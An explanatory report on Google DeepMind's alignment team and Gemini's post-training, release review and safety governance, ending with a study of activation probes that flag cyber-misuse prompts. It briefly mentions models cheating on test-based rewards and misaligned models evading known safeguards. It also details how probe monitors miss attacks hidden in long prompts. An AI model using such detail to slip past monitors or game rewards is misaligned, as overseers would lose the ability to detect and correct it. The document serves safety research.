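# How far Google DeepMind's alignment researchers influence Gemini's post-training and launch decisions

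## Who builds Gemini, who works on its safety, and who approves a release

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, develops Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models. The models run Google's Gemini chatbot, parts of its search engine, and a paid service on which other companies build their own products. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that by the end of November 2026, Google had released four new versions within a few months: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

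*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the AGI Safety and Alignment team as Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and alignment means getting such a system to pursue what its makers intend. Rohin Shah leads the group, which this report calls the alignment team.

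Outsiders can answer that only in part. A finished model doesn't show which team changed what, and Google decides on training and launches in internal meetings. Shah and Farquhar write that most of their team's work on mitigations (measures that reduce a risk) is unpublished, so the team may have more influence than the public record shows, or a good deal less. Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Google wants customers and regulators to trust its models, and the team is recruiting. The fullest account is an interview Shah gave to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, in which he stressed that the opinions were his own and not Google's. He also argued that judging a company's safety practice requires detailed knowledge of it, which is why he favours outside auditors with real access, and judging claims about his own team requires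 the same kind of knowledge.

### How Google makes a Gemini model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training is the process of adjusting these weights. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text and other data. It acquires most of its knowledge this way, along with many characters, tones and attitudes from the writing. Pretraining does not reward it for being helpful or for refusing dangerous requests.

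A safety team can influence pretraining by choosing the data. Shah told 80,000 Hours that expert opinion on one such choice had reversed. Two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding more writing about AI alignment to the pretraining data, so that the model would be a better assistant for alignment research. The prevailing view now is that developers should remove such writing. A model that has learned about malicious AIs from text might adopt that persona after clumsy later training, and a misaligned model that knows the planned safeguards in detail could evade them more easily. Shah cited this reversal as a reason against binding promises, and he did not say in the interview what Google removes from Gemini's data. Mistakes in pretraining are also slow to undo, because correcting them can mean repeating much of the run.

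Post-training covers everything after that, and turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its two main parts are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example responses that people write, generate or select. A safety team can supply examples in which the assistant declines to help with a weapon, or answers a frank medical question rather than needlessly refusing. In RL, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the scorer can be a set of automatic tests. For qualities that no test can measure, developers often train a separate reward model on people's judgements of which response is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

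Safety staff can intervene in RL by writing prompts, changing what the scorer rewards, or changing how much of the training goes to safety tasks. But they do not control everything that matters for safety, because other teams design parts of the training. For example, if another team's scorer for programming tasks rewards any output that passes the tests, the model may learn to cheat on them. RL also affects the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, which people or other programs can inspect. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* that pretraining and RL remain the basic steps even as Google turns Gemini into an agent, a system that uses software tools to act on a person's behalf.

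Production, the setup that serves real users, combines the model's weights with other software. Filters check requests and responses. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model while it runs, can flag a harmful request that a text filter would miss. The serving system runs the model on Google's computers, quickly and cheaply enough for very large numbers of users, and any added check has to work within that system.

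Shah told 80,000 Hours that the difference between the weights and the surrounding software matters greatly in practice because Google must produce one set of weights, running on one serving system, that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including instruction-following, speed, support for many languages, and safety. A change meant to improve one has unforeseen effects on others. Filters outside the model are much easier to update, and Google can aim them at a particular problem after release. He added that filters cannot solve everything. For example, a filter that blocks a request for a dangerous recipe does little to stop an agent from taking a bad step halfway through a long, legitimate task.

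### The teams and their tasks

Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the alignment team works on more severe harms, from more advanced AI, than the rest of Google DeepMind does. Its members study how to monitor agents, how to interpret a model's internals, how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and how to test for sabotage. They have access to Google's most capable models, to information about how colleagues produced them, and to substantial computing power. This access makes it possible for the team to influence the models, but the team could also study them closely without changing them.

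For years the team largely avoided working on Gemini's current priorities. Shah and Farquhar write that it did so because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. They now think that current models resemble the ones that could greatly speed up AI research, so progress on current models should carry over to those later ones. A new area of work called Deep Alignment therefore picks projects likely to generalise to later systems and works with Gemini teams to put them into production. In the recruitment post, they concede that their focus on future systems has probably made them late to useful opportunities with current ones. The admission is believable because it does not flatter the team, and it suggests that the team has only recently tried to shape Gemini's ordinary training.

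Another group, Gemini Safety, is responsible for the safety training of current models. The clearest public description of its work is a job advertisement of 5 June 2026, Google's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026). The successful applicant will design and ship SFT and RL "recipes" that give Gemini models safety and alignment properties, build tests of whether the training works in real use, and work directly in the post-training pipeline. Google tells applicants, "You own the path from research to production." The advertisement lists as partners the alignment team, whose research the new employee will bring into practical training, and the Gemini post-training organisation. In a second posting under the same title (2026), dated 10 June, Google DeepMind asks for experience with RLHF and reward models as well as safety systems outside the model.

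Job advertisements describe what an employer wants, and actual practice may be less tidy, but the division of labour is clear enough. An idea from the alignment team that requires changing Gemini's weights normally has to go through people in Gemini Safety and in post-training, who have their own priorities and deadlines. Google also tells applicants that output filters and refusal training were designed for single exchanges and are not enough for agents that plan and act over long periods. In June 2026 it was still looking for a senior person to rethink the approach.

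The AI Responsibility team assesses Google's models across the range of risks, while the alignment team is a research group concerned with the most extreme ones. Outsiders can easily confuse the two because both work on "safety" and contribute to the same public documents. Security staff protect the weights from theft and watch for misuse of Google's systems. Shah and Farquhar report that their team has worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring into agents that Google uses internally, where a badly behaved model could do harm without any public launch.

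Product teams decide what Gemini must do for users of the chatbot, search and the paid service, and delays affect them most directly. The post-training leads have to meet all these demands with one set of weights. Kavukcuoglu is above them. During the leadership changes of August 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would head Google DeepMind, report to him and oversee Gemini. But five people told Reuters, for *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, that Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of model development more than a year earlier.

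### The merger of 2023 and Anca Dragan's two jobs

Google bought DeepMind, then an independent laboratory in London, in 2014. In April 2023 it merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its own AI research group, to form Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders. The merger put researchers who had studied long-term risk for years in the same division as the builders of Google's main commercial model. Working alongside a model's builders lets researchers see how it was developed and talk to the people training it, but it also ties them to a division that has to earn revenue. Reuters describes DeepMind gradually losing autonomy after 2014, as Google pushed for AI that would improve its software and make money.

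In early 2024 Google DeepMind brought its safety work together in an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan. Dragan is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how machines can learn what people want. According to her biography on Underline, *Anca Dragan*, she is on leave to run the organisation. She was responsible for the safety of current Gemini models as well as longer-term research. She later became co-lead of Gemini post-training. Shah told 80,000 Hours about the move and named her as his manager. That conversation took place after the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and before Anthropic, a rival company, issued the third version of its safety policy in February 2026. She therefore held the post by February 2026 at the latest, but the exact starting date is unclear. An undated profile from the research organisation FAR.AI,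 *Anca Dragan*, lists her older title and may predate the move. It is not established whether she kept the post-training job through the changes of August 2026.

Her second job, as a co-lead of post-training, lets her put a safety method into the training plan herself, whereas a head of safety has to ask someone else to do it. But she is also responsible for whether Gemini writes good code and is ready on time, and when those aims conflict with safety she has to weigh them as any other manager in that job would. Her appointment gave the alignment team a sympathetic superior who helped run post-training, but it does not show how often she decided in the team's favour.

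### Who reviews a release

Google tests a model at several points before launch. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before its release. At Google, the people building a model run development evaluations to guide their own work, and a group outside the model team runs assurance evaluations to inform the release decision. Some of these tests concern everyday harms. Shah said that before any launch Google checks whether a model will help write a suicide note or incite violence, and that it will hold back a model if the results are bad enough.

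Google has a separate policy for severe risks from the most capable AI models, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1. The framework is built around critical capability levels, at which a model without added safeguards could pose a severe risk, such as by giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Google commits to identifying these levels, testing throughout a model's life for signs that it is reaching one, and preparing safeguards in advance. Shah and Farquhar say that the alignment team did much of the early work on the framework and that the effort has since spread to many teams across Google. The alignment team therefore has lasting influence through rules it helped write and others now apply, but it is one participant among many when Google applies them to a particular model.

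Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment process that identifies risks, analyses the model's abilities and ends with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". These determinations require judgement as well as test scores. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the company used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement to work out how the model might help an attacker with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. Because so much is left to judgement, it matters a great deal who makes the determination.

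Public documents give little detail about who approves a release. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of company policies on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage from the 2025 text of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Under that passage, when a model reaches an alert threshold, which Google sets below the critical level, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a response plan. Google gives three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Because the passage uses "such as" and "and/or", it is unclear which council must approve the plan and whether one is enough. The passage also covers only the response to an alert, not the approval of every launch. According to the outside summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety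 Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 has since added a governance section, and it may no longer name the three councils.

Google does not publish the councils' minutes or votes, so outsiders cannot tell how long a council discussed a released model, whether anyone from the alignment team objected, or whether an objection changed the plan. Shah describes his team's role as advisory, with executives such as Pichai making the final decision on a launch.

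The outcome of the process appears in two kinds of document. A model card briefly describes a model, its tests and its known limits. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the purpose of a model card as providing essential information, including safety performance and approaches to mitigation. A frontier safety report covers the assessment under the Frontier Safety Framework in more detail. Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier safety* directs readers to these reports for full results and to the model cards for summaries. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he values the report as a formal determination that a model is safe to release. The report therefore gives the conclusion but seldom the argument that led to it.

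### Four kinds of influence

"Influence on Gemini" can mean quite different things, and a team may have plenty of one kind and none of another.

Influence over the weights means changing what the model learns, through the pretraining data, the SFT examples or the rewards in RL. This is the deepest kind of influence, because the learned behaviour is present wherever Google runs the model, including inside the company. It is also the hardest to get, because of the hundred competing requirements Shah described, and the hardest to verify. If the alignment team publishes a training method and the next Gemini model behaves better, the method may have caused the improvement, or Gemini Safety may have achieved it another way. Only a statement that Google used the method in a released model, or a comparison of checkpoints with and without it, would show which.

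A team can also work on the systems around the model: filters, activation probes, and monitors that watch what an agent does. These don't change the model's weights, so they interfere with fewer of the other requirements, and Google can adjust them after launch. But they work only where they are installed, so a probe on the public chatbot doesn't protect an internal tool that lacks it. The model may also still have the tendency that they are meant to catch.

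Launch timing includes the release date, whether to release at all, and who gets access first. Google may postpone a model because safety tests went badly, because the model writes worse code than a competitor's, or because the company lacks the computers to serve it. Since a delay alone doesn't show its cause, it counts as evidence of the alignment team's influence only if someone in a position to know connects it with the team's advice.

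The last kind concerns what Google discloses, and when. Staff who run a test may have little say over whether or how soon the result appears in a model card. The spokesperson who told Fortune in April 2025 that the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro were complete also said that the model card was still to come, so users had the model before they could see the evidence. Disclosure doesn't change the model itself, but it lets outsiders check a company's judgement, and a team that expects publication has more leverage when it asks for a test to be done properly.

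## The alignment team's advisory role in model changes and launches

The alignment team can advise Google against launching a Gemini model, but it cannot stop the launch. Rohin Shah said so when 80,000 Hours asked him whether his team had a hard veto over any part of training or deploying a future AGI. He said that if Sundar Pichai or another decision-maker disagrees with the team's recommendation, the decision-maker's view prevails.

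Shah was speaking for himself, and his answer is no longer recent. He recorded the interview with Rob Wiblin on 4 December 2025, according to a forum post by Wiblin, and the podcast directory Play Podcasts lists the release date as 2 June 2026. Shah was therefore describing Google DeepMind a few weeks after the launch of Gemini 3 Pro and well before the leadership changes of August 2026. The recording date also means that Anca Dragan was already co-leading Gemini post-training by early December 2025.

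### From an objection to a decision

If Shah thinks something is wrong with a model, he raises it with Dragan, his manager. If she agrees, she takes it one level higher and recommends that Google not launch the model. Executives then decide, and Pichai can overrule her.

Dragan or someone above her could reject an objection. Shah described no way around Dragan if she disagrees, and she would be judging a complaint about a model whose training she helps run. He cited her post-training job as a reason to take the route seriously, because it gives her a lot of influence. That is fair, since executives are more likely to listen to someone who helped build the model than to a research manager who did not. But that influence depends on Dragan and her job, so the route would be weaker if someone with less standing replaced her, even if the rules stayed the same.

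Shah did not say who receives the recommendation. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". Dragan's recommendation would presumably go to this forum or to the executives responsible for it. Google does not list the forum's members there or explain what happens if Pichai and the forum disagree.

Most of the other safety bodies are also advisory. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, evaluates projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams behind them, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on long-term questions. The 2025 text of the Frontier Safety Framework gave councils a firmer role, but only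 in approving a response plan after a model had reached an alert threshold. The alignment team's lack of a veto is therefore normal at Google and doesn't suggest that executives exclude this team in particular.

The alignment team's role in training decisions is also advisory, so it could propose a pause in development but not order one. Shah said that his team tries to foresee problems three months to five years ahead, and that if Google were unprepared for one, its options would include slowing or pausing development.

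In the interview, Shah named no launch that his team had opposed or stopped. The team may never have escalated an objection to the highest level. It may also have raised problems that colleagues fixed before anyone needed to recommend against a launch, or lost arguments that remain confidential. Shah's views make it plausible that the team had few objections. He considers catastrophic misalignment unlikely, and he told 80,000 Hours that the problems that first worried him, such as models whose arguments people cannot follow, do not arise with current systems. A team led by someone with that view would have had little reason before December 2025 to oppose a launch over existential risk. It is therefore quite possible that the escalation route has never been used in a dispute where Google had a lot to lose.

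### Tests that can hold a model back

Shah says that bad enough results in pre-launch tests for help with suicide notes or incitement can by themselves hold a model back, whereas when he objects, he has to persuade several people in turn.

He did not say how bad the numbers must be or who sets the limit, and he gave no example of a model that failed. The company's documents are a little more specific about child safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card from July, states that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" that expert teams had developed. Specialists in Google's Trust & Safety organisation, outside the model's development team, also carry out red teaming, deliberately trying to provoke harmful output. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* has the same wording about thresholds for an earlier model. The July card does not give the values of the thresholds,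 so readers can't judge how demanding they are. Still, the company evidently accepts fixed conditions on a launch when it has agreed on the harm, the test and the limit.

Other groups run most of this work, so it is not evidence of the alignment team's influence. Shah did not describe the team as having a comparable limit for severe misalignment, such as a score on a sabotage test above which Google would not release a model.

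Shah's reason for running behavioural tests before every launch would also apply to such a test. He argued that a model's abilities grow fairly smoothly from one version to the next, but its inclination to do bad things depends on the details of post-training, where a small change can have a large effect. Good behaviour in the last model is therefore weak evidence about the next one. Shah said that if Google's case for a model's safety depends on the model not being malicious, Google has to check that before release. He is less strict about when to test for dangerous capabilities, because he thinks a safety margin and results from an earlier model can be enough.

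Google tries to release a finished model as soon as it can, which leaves little time for safety tests. Shah acknowledged that safety staff can push back and ask for more time, but only up to a point.

### Why few safety changes reach the weights

Stopping a launch is a rare and drastic step, and a safety team would normally hope to improve the model well before then. According to Shah, the main obstacle to doing so is that a single model has to meet about a hundred requirements, and a change that helps with one can harm another.

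Small risks add up across so many requirements. Suppose a change has an independent 1 per cent chance of harming each of 99 other requirements. The probability that it harms at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>99</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Nobody outside Google knows the real chances, and they are surely not independent. But if they are anything like these, the people running post-training have good reason to ask for evidence of how a safety improvement affects the other requirements before they accept it.

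Shah gave the example of adding a dataset to post-training, which he said is easy to try but sometimes makes the model worse at something totally unrelated, so Google can't use the dataset. A researcher might, for instance, write several thousand conversations in which the assistant responds carefully to a user who seems to be in danger. Engineers would then train one checkpoint with the conversations and one without. The first might do better on the safety measure but worse on long programming tasks, even though none of the conversations mentioned programming. The researcher could use fewer examples, or mix them with programming data, and try again. Each attempt would take computing power and staff time, and leave less time before launch.

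Shah told 80,000 Hours that he would find a dataset fairly compelling if it addressed a real problem, clearly improved one measure, and did not worsen the three others it seemed most likely to harm. He does not expect anyone to check all hundred requirements in advance, and he conceded that side effects are hard to test for.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.6 Flash even though it scored 3.31 percentage points lower than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on an automated test of the tone of its refusals. According to the July model card, the newer model improved by 1.35 points on the company's content-safety test for text and by 5.45 points on the multilingual version. The company describes the loss of tone as slight and says it had no effect on overall safety. It gives no cause for the drop, which may be unrelated to the safety gains. But the release shows that somebody at Google decides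 which losses to tolerate. They might accept a dataset that makes refusals a little brusque but reject one that makes the model worse at programming. Dragan's place in post-training may therefore matter more for these routine choices than for the rare recommendation against a launch.

Wiblin asked whether such a fragile process would prevent Google from reacting quickly to a new safety concern. Shah replied that it does to some extent, although filters outside the model help. He suggested that people who want a company to adopt a safety measure should think of it as apathetic, even though he believes Google DeepMind does care. Its staff are busy and can make only a few safety changes at a time, so whoever proposes one must explain exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else.

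Shah's evidence that the company cares is that DeepMind has funded an AGI safety team since before he joined, when nobody required it to. This is good evidence that the company values the research, but weaker evidence of how much delay or lost performance Google would accept for safety, because funding a research team is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back Gemini.

### What is easy to adopt, and what is hard

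Shah listed datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors as contributions that are relatively easy for Google to adopt. Metrics and evaluations measure a model without altering it. Monitors check the model in use and can alert staff, without requiring the teams that train the weights to change anything. Only datasets change what the model learns and can cause the side effects described above. The alignment team can therefore contribute most easily by measuring and monitoring Gemini, but neither improves the model's behaviour until someone acts on the results.

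Other proposals are harder to adopt. If a safety method adds several steps between the model's answer and the user, the user waits longer and Google pays for more computing. Shah thought a long delay would probably rule a method out. A method that reads the model's internal numbers and connects them to the software directing an agent needs work from many teams, so it is much harder to introduce than a monitor that one team can run. He also advised researchers to try the simplest method first and make a serious effort with it, because academic incentives favour elaborate methods over plain ones that work. He said research that explains a problem without offering a solution or a measurement may be valuable later, but Google is unlikely to use it now.

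The company also has to believe that the problem matters. Shah's example was the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. For some time researchers treated successful jailbreaks as proof that companies could not align their models. Shah said Google DeepMind had not tried to stop them, because it was not worried about misuse at the models' level of ability. The company began working on defences once models seemed capable enough for serious misuse, and Shah said it would now definitely use good research on such defences.

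The outside work that Shah considers most useful is Redwood Research's on AI control, which means designing safeguards that still work if a model tries to evade them. Google DeepMind already planned to monitor its systems. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, contributed a way to compare monitoring arrangements by how safe and how useful they are, and a distinction between models that developers can trust to do the monitoring and models that they cannot. Shah expects that, in the medium term, Google will rely mainly on arguments based on AI control to make the case that misalignment in Gemini won't cause harm inside the company.

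He gave this advice to outside researchers, but his own team has hired with the same obstacles in mind. He told 80,000 Hours that over the previous year or two, the team had come to need people who would put an obvious idea into practice more than people who would look for the ideal one and write a paper about it.

### Whether the team should have a veto

Shah rejected the assumption behind the listeners' question. He said that asking for a veto treats his team as the company's adversary, needing hard power to get its way whatever everyone else thinks. He considers that an unhealthy way to run a company. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information so they can make the right decisions.

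Advice works well if executives would otherwise misunderstand a risk, but it does not help if they understand the warning and want to launch anyway. Google earns money from a successful release, while much of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on other people, so a well-informed executive could still accept more risk than the public would want. Shah describes a busy company with short launch schedules, which strengthens the case for a veto, because colleagues can put off advice more easily than they can ignore someone whose approval they need. A veto does not have to make people enemies, just as a hospital pharmacist can refuse to dispense a dangerous dose and still work well with the doctor who prescribed it.

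Wiblin made a related argument for public commitments. A company can use them to guard against later temptation and to tell its rivals what it will do, which may ease the race between them. Commitments also give people who can't judge whether the staff mean well something specific to demand.

Shah answered that the best course changes as research advances, and that commitments don't bind anyway, because a company that wants to escape a promise in a blog post will find a way. He cited Anthropic, which used the word "commit" freely in the first version of its safety policy and later softened much of the language, a change he approved of. He also argued that any rule written in advance is crude, and that either clever people will find a way around it or it will be so strict that companies refuse to accept the burden.

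Most of this counts much more against written promises than against a veto. A person with a veto decides after seeing the evidence, so a veto doesn't go out of date when the research changes. Shah largely agreed with Wiblin that good decisions depend on wise, well-motivated people who know the details, and a veto would give such people more power. He has also long recognised how much depends on management. The topic list for an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, includes the point that knowing how to align a model isn't enough if a lab's managers choose the wrong methods.

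His argument about enforcement does apply to an internal veto, because Google could withdraw the veto, or replace the person who held it, as easily as it could rewrite a promise. A veto might also make colleagues less willing to show the team unfinished work, and the team might save it for emergencies and say less about smaller problems. But Pichai can now reject a recommendation without anyone outside a small group knowing, whereas more people would notice if he abolished a formal veto in order to launch a model. Shah makes a good case that advice is enough for everyday cooperation, but he does not address cases where executives have heard the advice and the stakes are high.

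### Outside auditors instead of promises

Shah prefers outside auditors to promises. The auditors would spend a long time studying the details of a company's practice and publish their findings, probably with some parts removed. He argued that they would know enough to make careful judgements without having employees' biases.

Wiblin compared this with central banks, whose experts are in constant contact with the banks they oversee. Shah said he would want almost exactly that model. Bank supervisors also have legal powers to demand records and restrict what a bank does. If the comparison holds, Shah's preferred system includes binding power, held by people whom Google's executives cannot dismiss.

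Outside auditing is difficult because auditors need access. Wiblin proposed that a company could at least promise to admit any evaluator who met reasonable requirements. Shah thought this was better than most commitments, but he could imagine it backfiring. Tests of whether a model can help make weapons of mass destruction involve dangerous information, and many outside evaluators probably protect information less well than Google does. A company may also have good reason to keep its training methods secret. But if Google makes no promise and no law requires access, auditors can see only what Google chooses to show them. Shah was unsure whether the kind of auditing he wants is possible in the current political climate.

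As a substitute, Shah suggested scorecards, and he named AI Lab Watch as his favourite. Zach Stein-Perlman runs it, apparently part-time, and rates companies on how they handle catastrophic risks after reading their policies and safety reports closely. Shah said companies might compete for better ratings if they came to accept such a scorecard as fair. He was not sure that AI Lab Watch had achieved anything useful yet.

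He also finds Google's word easier to trust than that of Anthropic or OpenAI, because Google is so wary of making commitments it might not keep. But about three months before the interview, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, is an accusation from critics, but it shows why outside checks are still needed when a company is careful about what it says.

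Google reports that it gave the UK government's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google has considerable discretion over this outside testing. In a submission to the OECD, it wrote that it "may use" additional external evaluators if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a critical capability level. These evaluators study what a model can do. The kind of auditor Shah wants could also examine how Google graded its own tests and, with enough access, find out whether anyone advised against a launch and how executives responded.

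## Activation probes against misuse, a research method that reached Gemini

Activation probes are the clearest published case of the alignment team's research reaching Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes meant to detect attempts to misuse Gemini in cyberattacks. These small classifiers only read the model's internal activations, so Google could add them without retraining Gemini.

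### The change of priority on jailbreaks

Google DeepMind had little use for such probes while it saw no serious risk of misuse and did not try to stop jailbreaks. Shah told 80,000 Hours that this was still the company's position a year or two before the interview. At the time, the company took safety to mean protecting users from harmful, unintended model behavior, whereas someone who tricks a model into answering gets what they asked for.

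The priority changed as the models became more capable. As evidence of the danger, Kramár and colleagues cite reports from Google and Anthropic. In August 2025, Google wrote in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model gave "uplift in some stages of some harm journeys" involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers had used AI to break into computer systems.

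The earlier policy was reasonable only if the company could build a defence before it needed one. The usual defence is to train a model to refuse, but Kramár and colleagues consider current training methods too easy to defeat. They therefore study monitoring, in which a separate system checks each prompt. The obvious monitor is a second language model told to look for attacks, but if it is as capable as the first, checking every prompt could double the cost of running the service. A probe avoids most of that cost because Gemini has already done most of the computation it needs.

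### What a probe computes

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each layer. Kramár and colleagues took the activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. Activations at that layer contain a good deal of information about the text's meaning, and a small classifier can learn to use them to recognize requests for help with an attack.

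The simplest classifier is a linear probe. It has one learned weight for each number in the list. If x<sub>j</sub> is the list for token j, w is the list of weights and n is the number of tokens, then

score = (1/n) Σ<sub>j</sub> w · x<sub>j</sub>

For each token, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results to get one number, w · x<sub>j</sub>. It then averages these numbers over the prompt and adds a learned constant. A standard function converts the result into a value between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if that value is above a chosen threshold. To train the probe, researchers collect prompts labelled as harmful or harmless and adjust w and the constant until the values match the labels as closely as possible.

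An average treats every token alike, although most of the tokens in a harmful prompt may be innocent. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. Kramár and colleagues first pass the activations through a small neural network to get a shorter list y<sub>j</sub> for each token, and then compute

score = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> (v · y<sub>j</sub>), where a<sub>j</sub> = exp(q · y<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(q · y<sub>k</sub>)

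Here v takes the place of w, and q determines how much each token counts. The shares a<sub>j</sub> add up to 1, so the result is now a weighted average. The researchers run several such calculations, called heads, and add their results, so that different heads can respond to different signs of an attack.

### The failure on long prompts

Cybersecurity is hard for any classifier because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A student may ask how a famous data breach happened, and a programmer may ask for help finding weaknesses in some code. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested their probes on both attack requests and harmless security questions that resemble them. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled these examples. The tests also included ordinary requests from Google's products, with personal details removed, and conversations that become malicious only after several turns.

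The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. It had no long prompts, although Gemini can accept about a million tokens at once and programmers use that capacity to submit whole codebases. The researchers built prompts of that kind for the tests, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Of the older probes, the linear probe missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long prompts and the attention probe missed 88 per cent, although the attention probe had missed only about 10 per cent of short attacks.

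Averaging scores across all tokens can cause a probe to miss a few suspicious tokens in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, of which 20 score 10 each and the other 80 score −1. The average is 1.2, so a probe with a threshold of zero flags the prompt. If the same 20 tokens appear in a prompt of 100,000, with all the others still scoring −1, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe does not flag it. An attention probe reduces this problem by giving more weight to the suspicious tokens, but the small weights on many thousands of other tokens can still add up to more.

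Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. Each head takes the score of its single highest-scoring token, so no amount of harmless text can dilute it:

score = Σ<sub>h</sub> max<sub>j</sub> (v<sub>h</sub> · y<sub>j</sub>)

MultiMax missed only 0.4 per cent of long attacks, but it also flagged nearly 8 per cent of harmless long prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82 per cent of the harmless prompts. A longer prompt is more likely to contain a token with a misleadingly high score. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged, and one of 900,000 tokens would have a chance of about 59 per cent.

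The researchers selected a compromise design for further study. It computes an attention-weighted average over each run of 10 neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. Averaging reduces the effect of one stray token, and harmless text outside those 10 tokens doesn't affect the average. This rolling probe missed 3 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long prompts, even though the researchers had trained it only on short prompts.

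Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked and gave a slightly lower overall error, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations were too large to fit in the chips' memory all at once. A better probe design gave nearly the same result without that expense, which also made it practical to try many more designs. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and improves a program, to generate and test about 2,500 of them. Starting from an attention probe, it arrived at designs similar to MultiMax. Its best probe did about as well as the rolling one, but its success on long prompts is less surprising because the search used some long prompts to score candidates.

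### Error rates and cost

Kramár and colleagues compared the classifiers using a single weighted error rate. A false alarm on an ordinary request counted 10 times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare among real prompts and they wanted a classifier that almost never interrupted ordinary users. The table gives some of their results, with lower figures being better.

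| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
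| Rolling probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's best probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as monitor | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitor | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 2.21% |

The rolling probe performs almost as well as the two stronger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and it beats the cheapest one. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant outperforms every language model they tested, but its error in their results is 2.50 per cent, higher than that of Flash or Pro. Their more cautious claim, that the best probes are comparable to those models, fits the figures better.

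Even that ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. In an earlier version, the researchers gave them a fifth of their final weight, and the rolling probe had an error of 0.88 per cent, compared with 0.94 for Pro and 1.32 for Flash. But the probe then missed about 17 per cent of short attacks, roughly twice as many as under the final weighting, and the researchers changed the weights because misses were too frequent.

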